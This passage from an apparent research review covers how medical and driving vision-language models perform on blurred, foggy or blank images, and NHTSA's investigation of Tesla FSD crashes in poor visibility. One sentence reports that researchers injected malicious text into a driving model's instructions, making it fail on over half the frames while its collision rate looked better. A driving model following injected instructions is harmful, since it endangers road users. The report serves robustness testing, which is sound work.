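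The layout of the question affected the answers, as it did when MedGemma was shown black retinal pictures. Shuffling the options and adding a few fillers changed 40–99% of the answers about real mammograms. Nam and colleagues tested whether a model detects that evidence is missing. They did not test blurred or noisy mammograms, so their results don't show how weak the evidence must become before a model detects that it is inadequate.

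### Accuracy and calibration in medical classifiers

Many medical systems are classifiers like CLIP, which give each possible label a probability instead of writing an answer. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces MediMeta-C, a corruption benchmark for such classifiers. It applies seven corruptions at five severities to five image collections, making 175 test sets. The collections cover blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and cross-sections of the retina.

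The scoring follows ImageNet-C but uses CLIP, which had no special medical training, as the reference. A good score therefore means only that a model made fewer errors than CLIP. Imam and colleagues conclude that existing medical models degrade severely when images are corrupted and that no model does well on every type of image. They report that one model became more robust after they retrained a small part of its image encoder on a few clean images from each collection. They argue that the variety of training images matters more than the number.

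*Understanding the Robustness of Vision-Language Models to Medical Image Artefacts*, published by Cheng and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, is a narrower predecessor of MedQ-Deg that also covers models that write answers. According to Liu and colleagues, its benchmark has 6,600 questions, three kinds of image and five kinds of degradation, and tests only whether a model can detect disease.

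Neither benchmark was designed to test calibration. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) measured it in *MVC-Bench*, running more than 1,600 experiments with classifiers for retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They tuned each classifier on one collection of images and tested it on collections from elsewhere. The new images differed in equipment, patients and how common each disease was. A hospital that installs a model faces all of these differences at once, but the results do not isolate the effect of image quality.

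Calibration was worse on new image collections than on familiar ones in all 12 combinations of classifier and image type, and the average ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.19. In the worst case, the accuracy of a version of CLIP for retinal photographs fell from 69% to 33%, and its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.34. MedCLIP, an X-ray classifier, was more accurate on the new images (79%, up from 66%), but its ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.29.

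A hospital also can't assume that the best calibration method on familiar images will be the best on new ones. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods on both and found almost no correlation between the rankings (−0.06 on average). Their own method, which changes the training to make the correct label stand out more from the others, had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 combinations on familiar images but in only 4 on new ones.

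### Can models recognise a poor scan?

A model that could reliably rate image quality might warn a doctor about a degraded image even if its confidence in the diagnosis never changed. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer asked 16 open models to rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5 in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (July 2026).

Pixelation lowered the ratings most, by 21% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by less than 1%. The small effect of brightness may be reasonable, since changes in brightness and contrast also reduced accuracy the least in MedQ-Deg. MedGemma-27B reacted most strongly to degradation overall and lowered its ratings of pixelated retinal photographs by 68%.

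Other models made errors that would defeat the purpose of a quality check. InternVL3.5-14B rated the quality of mammograms 31% higher after the researchers added impulse noise, which scatters random bright and dark dots. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the dots for calcifications, the small specks of calcium that radiologists look for in a mammogram. If so, the noise could also affect a diagnosis, although the researchers did not ask for one.

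The ratings also depended on text unrelated to the picture. Telling the models that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised the average rating by 17%. Telling them that it came from an old device lowered the average by 15%, and by 38% for both versions of MedGemma. The description of the device affected the average rating almost as much as pixelation did. Scan files often include such information, so a check based on these ratings might accept a poor scan from a famous hospital and reject a good one from a small clinic.

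The most harmful category of degradation in MedQ-Deg includes CT and MRI reconstruction artefacts. MediMeta-C contains none of them, so it remains unknown whether these models would detect such artefacts. A clinic could instead use separate software to reject poor images, as one retinal screening system did with photographs.

### From test sets to patients

Clinical systems differ from the general models in these tests, which write answers. According to Nam and colleagues, most AI for mammography assists a radiologist, often as a second reader, and the systems studied in that role typically produce a risk score or mark a region of the image. The general models' error rates are therefore weak evidence of how these narrower systems handle a blurred mammogram.

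However, a person does not always review the images. Nam and colleagues cite a September 2026 announcement by Vara, whose system has received European certification to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. When no person checks a poor image, a model's confident error is less likely to be noticed in time.

The studies of degraded, missing or undamaged scans all compared the models' answers with labels in existing collections, and none followed patients. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues state that they make no claim about clinical diagnosis. A confident misreading harms a patient only if someone acts, or fails to act, because of it and the patient is worse off as a result. The studies measured none of those steps, so they establish a hazard but don't document any injuries or show that injuries are rare.

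To measure the harm, a hospital would need to record each scan's quality, the model's answer and confidence, the doctor's decision and the final diagnosis. It could then check whether poor scans led to more missed or mistaken diagnoses than good scans of similar patients, and whether the model had given the doctor any warning.

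## How do driving models behave when cameras are impaired?

Low sun, fog, dirt on the lens or a broken connection can impair a car's cameras, and the car keeps moving while software interprets the images. Some vision-language models in that software describe the scene, answer questions about it or explain driving decisions. Vision-language-action models also plan the car's path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, for example, uses images from several cameras to generate a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining it.

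*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes how a driving model's explanation of its actions could mislead. In the paper's example, a car is following another in fog when its model stops detecting the car ahead. The model's explanation then changes from slowing down for that car to "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear", with no indication that the image has deteriorated.

### High scores with a black image

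*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench to test whether models' answers about driving depend on the pictures. It has 200 road scenes and 1,261 questions in four tasks. The tasks are perception (what an object is doing), prediction (where it will go), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car will steer and how fast it will go). The researchers applied 15 corruptions to the pictures, including bad weather, water on the lens, failed cameras, motion blur and transmission errors. They also replaced the pictures with black ones.

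The study tested 12 models, most of them released in 2024, and used another language model to grade the answers from 0 to 100. Each table cell gives the scores for clean, damaged and black images. People answered only the multiple-choice questions and saw no black images.

| | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.7 / 38.3 / – | – | – | 69.5 / 54.1 / – |
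| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| DriveLM (trained for driving) | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

Image damage lowered people's scores by about a fifth but hardly affected GPT-4o's. When the images were black, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its clean-image score on the open-ended prediction and planning questions, and its behaviour score rose. Qwen2-VL-72B, however, lost almost all of its prediction score on black images.

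The grader rewarded explanations, which people did not write, so the human scores are not directly comparable with the models'. Accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions gives a fairer comparison. With clean pictures, people were right 93.3% of the time and GPT-4o 59.0%. With black pictures, GPT-4o was right 59.5% of the time. GPT-4o seemed robust to damaged pictures on these questions only because clean ones had given it no measurable advantage.

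The questions contain clues to their answers. One question is about the "moving status" of an object at a given position in the picture, and a position near the centre suggests a vehicle in the same lane, which is probably going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going Ahead" whatever the picture contained, and its larger version scored exactly 50.0% with both clean and black pictures. That answer was evidently right about half the time, so GPT-4o's 59% is less impressive than it looks beside the 33% expected from random guessing. Xie and colleagues chose scenes that gave a more even mix of answers than the collection they drew from, where "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the behaviour questions.

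Xie and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the damage. When asked to name the corruption, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time on average, the best open models 52%, and the two models trained for driving less than 20%. In another test, the question mentioned the damage, for example by referring to a snowy day. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14 points, and models more often replied that they could not answer from the picture. The researchers conclude that models have some awareness of corruption but acknowledge it only when prompted. The naming test is better evidence of awareness, because mentioning a crashed camera may have encouraged doubt. Some of the lost accuracy was also appropriate caution, which multiple-choice scoring counts as error.

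This limited ability to recognize corruption could help a system repair images. In the published version of the study, a vision-language model identifies the corruption and selects a matching restoration tool, and a separate detector then locates objects in the restored images. Restoration recovered roughly a quarter of the score that two such detectors had lost to the corruption.

### What the grader rewards

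The 95% figure depends partly on the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which compares texts without receiving the image. With water on the lens, Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians as the important objects, without giving their locations, and scored 60 out of 100. DriveLM listed particular cars but missed a cyclist and a red light, and scored 40. A generic list can therefore score higher than an attempt to describe the actual scene.

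The grader's score also depends on the information it receives. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the grader awarded 86 points when it had only the marking scheme and the two answers, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it also had a description of the object. An older measure, ROUGE-L, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. DriveLM scored far higher than the other models on this measure, but lower than GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B under the language-model grader. It had apparently learned the expected phrasing more than the content from its training on similar questions.

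### Accuracy and confidence under glare

DriveBench does not measure confidence. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, October 2026) measures both accuracy and confidence in five models with at most about 10 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general models. DriveFusionQA-4B answers questions about driving, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a newer version of NVIDIA's planning model that can also answer questions.

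The questions came from four collections. DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving-theory tests. NuScenes-QA has open-ended questions about views from several cameras, such as how many objects there are and what they are doing. STRIDE-QA has questions about distances and directions, and Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

The researchers simulated glare, fog, motion blur and partial blockage of the lens. Glare adds a bright spot centred on a random point $(c_x, c_y)$:

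$$I'=\min\left(255,\; I+255\,\alpha\, e^{-\left[(x-c_x)^2+(y-c_y)^2\right]/2r^2}\right)$$

The radius r is 150 to 300 pixels and the strength α is 1.0 to 1.5. At the middle of both ranges, everything within about 150 pixels of the centre becomes pure white. The simulated fog reduces contrast across the whole picture. This fog is less realistic than Fauzan and Surya's because it covers near and distant objects equally.

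Glare worsened results the most on NuScenes-QA. Each cell shows the result with clean images, then with glare. The AUROC is for VAUQ, the score based on entropy and hidden image patches.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% / 29.5% | 0.495 / 0.634 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0% / 29.8% | 0.547 / 0.633 | 0.64 / 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% / 37.2% | 0.295 / 0.404 | 0.65 / 0.52 |
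| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% / 45.1% | 0.191 / 0.219 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% / 36.4% | 0.238 / 0.220 | 0.62 / 0.55 |

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 12.6 points and its calibration error rose by 13.9 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% under glare. On the same assumption, Gemma's was about 93% in both conditions, so neither model became less confident when glare hid part of the road. Switching to the VAUQ signal would not have solved the problem, because it also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the five models.

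Fog, motion blur and lens blockage did much less harm, each lowering Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, though the strengths of the four corruptions are not comparable.

On DrivingVQA, the same glare changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 55.8% to 56.4% and its ECE from 0.215 to 0.198. No corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than about 2 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. Mammen and colleagues note that DrivingVQA questions combine the scene with driving knowledge, while NuScenes-QA depends more on counting and locating objects. The study did not test the models with black images, so it is unknown how many DrivingVQA questions they answered from the wording alone.

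DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on DrivingVQA, at 0.11 to 0.14, so a developer who looked only at calibration would choose it. But VAUQ could not distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. On the distance and direction questions, all five models were right at most 20% of the time, even with clean images.

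### Highlighting the relevant part of the picture

Mammen and colleagues also tried visual evidence augmentation (VEA), which uses the model's attention to find the parts of the picture relevant to the question and gives them more weight, without retraining the model. The table shows the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, across clean pictures and the four corruptions.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA | STRIDE-QA |
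|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.7 to +5.0 | −0.3 to +5.4 | +5.5 to +8.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.6 to +3.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 | −2.4 to +1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.4 to +1.4 | −4.0 to −1.2 | +1.1 to +3.3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +6.7 to +7.8 | +3.2 to +8.5 | −4.1 to −1.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | −0.4 to +1.3 | −1.4 to +1.3 | −1.6 to +1.4 |

VEA's best result with impaired cameras was a 5.4-point gain for Qwen3.5-9B under glare on NuScenes-QA, less than half of what the model had lost to glare. Most of the other large gains were about as big on clean images, so VEA seems to improve how models use images in general rather than compensate for the damage. Some of the gain on DrivingVQA may also come from longer replies, since the study lists a limit of 512 tokens for the VEA run and 128 for the ordinary run.

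Confidence estimates did not always improve when accuracy did. Alpamayo's accuracy on DrivingVQA rose by about 7 points, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse. VEA also takes time, usually less than a second but about 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres.

### Recognising which sensor to trust

Most of these tests use simulated damage. The *Unstructured Scene Benchmark* (Zheng et al., 2026) includes 20 simulated perturbations and extends testing to roads without the usual markings and layout. Seven open models receive six camera views and information about the car's motion. They answer multiple-choice questions, weighted so that planning counts most, and write short explanations, which a language model grades for reasoning and faithfulness to the images.

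*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) used recordings made in normal weather and in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. The recordings include lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which gives a coarser picture but works better in bad weather. The models received the camera picture along with overhead maps of the lidar and radar measurements. About 13,000 multiple-choice questions tested whether models knew how well each sensor registered an object and what the car should do about it.

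| Model | How visible is the object to this sensor? | Which sensor is most reliable? | What is the cautious action? | Where is the risk? | Is this path safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 27.7% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 19.4% | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2% | 44.1% | 99.8% | 60.1% | 79.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 99.6% | 56.8% | 42.5% |

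Yan and colleagues conclude that models can recognize that they should be cautious but not exactly what is risky. The first half of that conclusion may give the models too much credit. If the cautious action is nearly always correct, a model could score close to 100% by always choosing it, and the score would not show how often the model would brake unnecessarily.

Bad weather does not fully explain the weakness in judging visibility. GPT-5 answered correctly about 40% of the time in normal weather, 48% in snow and 38% in fog. The overhead maps may also contribute, since GPT-5 did worst on the radar maps. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped prepare the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

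Yan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other recordings from the same collection as the benchmark. Its benchmark scores rose from 41% to 66% for judging visibility and from 52% to 99% for judging paths. On DriveBench's simulated weather, however, it beat the original model by only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

### From answers to planned paths

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how poor sensor data affects the planned path itself. The model generates the car's path for the next three seconds as text. The study tested it on 5,689 recorded frames with simulated darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. Each table cell gives the average distance between the planned and recorded paths and the collision rate of the planned paths.

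| Version | Clean | Fog | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 0.43 m, 0.18% | 0.62 m, 0.29% | 0.65 m, 0.31% |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.41 m, 0.17% | 0.57 m, 0.25% |
| All sensors, after adaptation | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.44 m, 0.14% | 0.50 m, 0.19% |

The extra sensors almost eliminated the effect of fog, even though the researchers had degraded the lidar data too. For the darkness test, they left the lidar data intact because darkness does not affect lidar, yet the error still rose by nearly half. The model apparently kept relying on the dark images even though the lidar data was better, which is consistent with the poor sensor-selection results in ObsDriveBench.

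The adaptation in the last row uses token probability to choose between sensors. The model generates one path from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all inputs together. It treats the path with the highest probability as the most reliable and trains itself on 32 such examples. Token probability can stay high on unreadable images, but this method uses it only to rank the sources. Collisions fell in all six conditions.

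Another driving model in the study, OpenEMMA, had almost the same error in all six impaired conditions (1.08 to 1.10 metres, against 0.95 with clean images), and its collision rate never rose above the rate with clean images. It also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and steering. A planning model may therefore be able to rely on past motion instead of the images, much as a question-answering model can rely on the wording of the question.

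The usual measures leave out frames in which the model fails to produce a usable path. Liao and colleagues found how misleading this can be when they inserted malicious text into the model's instructions. Their model with all sensors failed on 2,916 frames, more than half, while its reported collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%. They therefore multiply the relative error by a penalty:

$$MCL2=\frac{L2_{corrupted}}{L2_{clean}}\left(1+\frac{N_{invalid}}{N}\right)$$

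This penalty is mild. A model that failed on half the frames would score only 50% worse, even though a car without a path has to stop or hand control to someone.

### Changed explanations as a warning

Alpamayo R1's explanations might help warn that its path has become unreliable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving sequences, first clean and then with noise, altered brightness or fog. The path's average error rose only slightly, from 2.00 metres to 2.09 in heavy fog and 2.30 under the heaviest noise. But the wording of the explanation changed in 34% of cases in heavy fog and 53% under the heaviest noise.

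The path differed from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures combine all 64 points of the path, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres at each point, which is enough to put a car in the next lane.

In heavy fog, 47% of the paths moved by more than 5 metres on the combined measure, but the average error barely rose, so many of the new paths must have been about as good as the old ones. A car in fog also has no clear picture of the same moment for comparison, so a monitor on the road would have to compare something else, such as the explanations for several slightly altered copies of the current picture.

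### What a question-answering score leaves out

In a moving car, a driving model's answer may change the steering or speed, which changes what the cameras record next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench2ADVLM* that researchers mostly test driving models on fixed inputs, without this feedback. If glare makes a model miss a parked van for one frame, the next frame may correct the error before the car responds. If the glare lasts through a bend, the same error could cause a crash, but accuracy measured on separate pictures is the same in both cases.

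Yan and colleagues say that multiple-choice accuracy is not a measure of driving performance. The path tests by Liao and colleagues and by Priyadershi and Frtunikj come closer to measuring it, but they also use recordings, so no car followed the planned paths. Driving measures also include at-fault collisions, time to collision, progress along the route and whether the car stays on the drivable area, all of which *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports for planners that are not language models.

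Question-answering scores also don't usually account for delay. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds to produce each path on a single research graphics card. A car at 50 km/h would travel 110 to 210 metres in that time, so a version used in a car would have to be much faster. A warning also has to arrive early enough for a person to take over, which is also an issue in the federal investigation of Tesla. To test this, researchers would need to record when visibility began to fail, when the system reported it, and how far the car was from the hazard when it did.

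## What do the Tesla low-visibility crashes show?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat supervises. It uses cameras alone to detect vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and plans a path from what it detects. Unlike the driving models in most benchmarks, it does not answer questions about the scene. A degradation detection system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the degradation detection system may have failed.

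Such an alert is a direct form of uncertainty reporting. It is meant to warn the driver that the car's view of the road has become unreliable, just as a low stated confidence should make a user doubt the reading of a blurred label. A driver who gets no alert is likely to assume the cameras are working. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA similarly asked Tesla how each alert "manages the conveyed confidence of the system to perform the driving task".

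Tesla has not published how the detection system works, so the crashes can't explain why vision-language models stay confident. They are evidence about whether a warning reaches a person in time to be useful, a later step that laboratory tests rarely cover.

### From radar to cameras alone

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the agency's first evaluation, Tesla developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. A car with only cameras can't compare them with radar, where a disagreement may reveal that one sensor is impaired, so it has to recognise from the images themselves that they are poor.

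On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints, identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The crash probably prompted the update, since NHTSA mentions changes that Tesla made in response to known crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) records that by October 2025 the agency had opened an audit of Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

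### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, whose opening document has the same title (NHTSA, 2026).

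| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | Controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Detection system failed to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle count refers to vehicles equipped with FSD, not those known to have failed, and newer model years account for at least part of the increase. The totals for deaths and injuries did not change, so the five added crashes seem not to have hurt anyone. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, two from Tesla, and none from consumer complaints.

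The change in the alleged defect matters more than the larger numbers. In 2024, NHTSA was asking whether FSD drove appropriately in poor visibility, but by 2026 it was asking whether FSD detected that its cameras were impaired and warned the driver. A system that drove no better in fog than FSD could therefore avoid this defect if it warned the driver early enough.

NHTSA alleges that in some of the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, and that in others it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. So far the agency says only that the data "raise concerns" and has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

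### How early must a warning come?

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part request sent to Tesla in July, covers low-visibility conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness if the wipers and headlights can deal with them. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the conditions that FSD recognises and drives through, those in which it hands control back to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. For handovers, it also asked for the timing of each step at each level of severity.

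| Interval | What a long interval would mean |
|---|---|
| From the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it | The detector is slow |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The car keeps driving on images it has already judged doubtful |
| From detection to the driver's alert | The system has information that the driver lacks |
| From the alert to disengagement | The driver has more time to take over |

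For each crash, NHTSA also asked how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact, and how fast the car was going when it hit.

A simple calculation shows why these intervals matter. Suppose a stationary car is a distance d ahead when glare blinds the cameras, and FSD continues at speed v. If the driver relies on the alert, takes $t_r$ seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, the alert must come within

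$$t_{alert} \le \frac{d}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}-t_r$$

seconds of the glare starting. With illustrative values of 100 km/h, 150 metres, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 1.9 seconds. If the system needs 3 seconds to recognise the glare and another half second to sound the alert, the car will hit the obstacle at about 89 km/h. At 50 km/h the limit would be 8.3 seconds, so the same alert would leave plenty of time.

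A test that only recorded whether the system detected the glare would count both cases as successes. An alert immediately before a crash is accurate, but it leaves the driver almost no time to react. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would help show how much warning a driver could get at a given speed.

The driver's reaction time also depends on what Tesla has led the driver to expect. If looking away raised the reaction time in the example from 1.5 to 3 seconds, the limit would fall from 1.9 to 0.4 seconds. NHTSA asked for Tesla's data on reaction times and how they vary with the position of the driver's hands. It also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. One Tesla post said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon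 Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

In a May 2024 email to Tesla, NHTSA objected that the company's social media posts showed disengaged drivers, although its manuals told drivers to stay vigilant. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers could encourage them to rely on it too much. In July 2026, the agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

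### A quieter alert

An update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is watching the road can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message on the screen. NHTSA asked why the alert was changed and requested any studies of the effect on safety. The request does not give the update's exact date or connect it to any of the nine crashes, so it is not evidence that the change caused one. The fatal crash happened in 2023, before the update.

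Tesla's reasons are not public, but false alarms are one possible explanation. Suppose the cameras are impaired for 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that raises an alert in 90% of the impaired minutes and 5% of the clear ones would give about 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones. Drivers might soon learn to ignore a chime that was wrong about five times out of six. Removing the chime would make false alerts less annoying but correct ones easier to miss, a trade-off that a more accurate detector would avoid.

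NHTSA's questions would let it check the detector's accuracy. The agency asked what confidence threshold triggers each alert and whether the driver can dismiss the alert. For two versions of the detector, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked for the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust, and for counts of true and false positives and negatives. From those counts the agency could calculate the share of impaired scenes that the detector misses and the share of clear scenes in which it raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

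The agency also asked about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the system miss more real hazards. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on 2 July, the date of the 24-part request, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unnecessary braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The investigation gave Tesla good reason to reduce false alarms, but no public evidence shows that doing so weakened the visibility warnings.

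### What Tesla says about its updates

Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible. At a briefing in April 2024, it told NHTSA that it makes clear in its manual, on-screen messages and a video that the car is not autonomous and the driver must stay vigilant. On this view, a driver who meets fog or low sun can see the problem through the windscreen and should slow down without waiting for an alert. That is reasonable in thick fog but less so in glare, because a driver with sunglasses or a lowered visor may see the road well and not realise that the cameras can't.

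Tesla has also changed the software. Its analysis found that the update it began in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That could mean the update would have prevented those crashes, or only that it would have alerted the drivers earlier. Tesla does not expect that it would have changed the other six. The analysis is confidential, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check which crashes it includes or what it assumes. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated detector as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

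Tesla's other main claim, made on an earnings call in April 2025, is that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance that glare causes. The name suggests software that works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. Raw readings can preserve differences in brightness that a finished picture loses, so the idea is plausible. But software can't recover detail from a part of the sensor that is at its maximum reading. The approach would probably help less with fog and dust, which block light from the vehicle ahead before it reaches the camera.

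NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. It also asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have helped in each crash, and to say whether the feature had led the company to adjust the detector's thresholds. The last question matters because a developer who believes glare no longer impairs the cameras might let the detector tolerate more of it. If that belief were wrong, drivers would get fewer warnings in the conditions where they need them.

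### The dispute over cameras alone

During the first evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wants the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and to the conditions in all nine crashes.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. That is a guess, although NHTSA's description gives it some support. The document could just as well record a few cases in which radar helped, without comparing them with cases in which it caused errors. It could help show whether and when Tesla knew of a safety gap, but NHTSA would still have to establish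 how well the current system warns drivers.

Musk has argued that removing radar makes the cars safer. In messages published by Electrek, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. In his view, ordinary radar had become a source of noise as the cameras improved, and the cars would be more likely to be safe with cameras alone. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available and reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

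Musk's argument has some merit, because software has to decide which sensor to trust when two disagree, and a false radar reading could make a car brake unnecessarily. But his claim is about overall safety, and the investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Removing radar could reduce crashes in clear weather, when most driving happens, and increase them in fog. In simulated tests by Liao and colleagues, adding lidar and radar almost eliminated the effect of fog on a driving model's planned path. However, that model was not Tesla's, and the result does not show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

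The alleged defect is also separate from the dispute over radar. A car with radar could still fail to meet NHTSA's standard if its software kept relying on impaired cameras and gave no warning, and a camera-only car could meet it by detecting early that visibility is too poor for its cameras.

### Limits of the crash data

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out how far the cars drove with FSD engaged and how much of that driving was in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare. Without that figure, nobody can compare FSD with human drivers, who also crash in such conditions, or with cars that have radar.

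The crashes also can't show how often the detector works, because when a driver heeds a warning, there is no crash to investigate. One writer at Electrek says that FSD has usually alerted him to bad weather in fog, but that sun glare can sometimes disable the system completely. This is only one driver's experience, but it suggests that the detector works some of the time. The nine crashes show that it may fail when the consequences are serious.

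The true number of crashes is probably higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, NHTSA also listed six recent incidents that might be related but that it had not yet analysed.

The count also depends on how recently FSD must have been engaged. NHTSA's 2024 request included crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2026, NHTSA shortened this window to 15 seconds. According to a letter from two senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Tesla's public safety statistics use 5 seconds. A crash 10 seconds after FSD handed control to the driver would therefore count under both NHTSA definitions but not in Tesla's statistics, while one 20 seconds after would count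 only under the 2024 definition.

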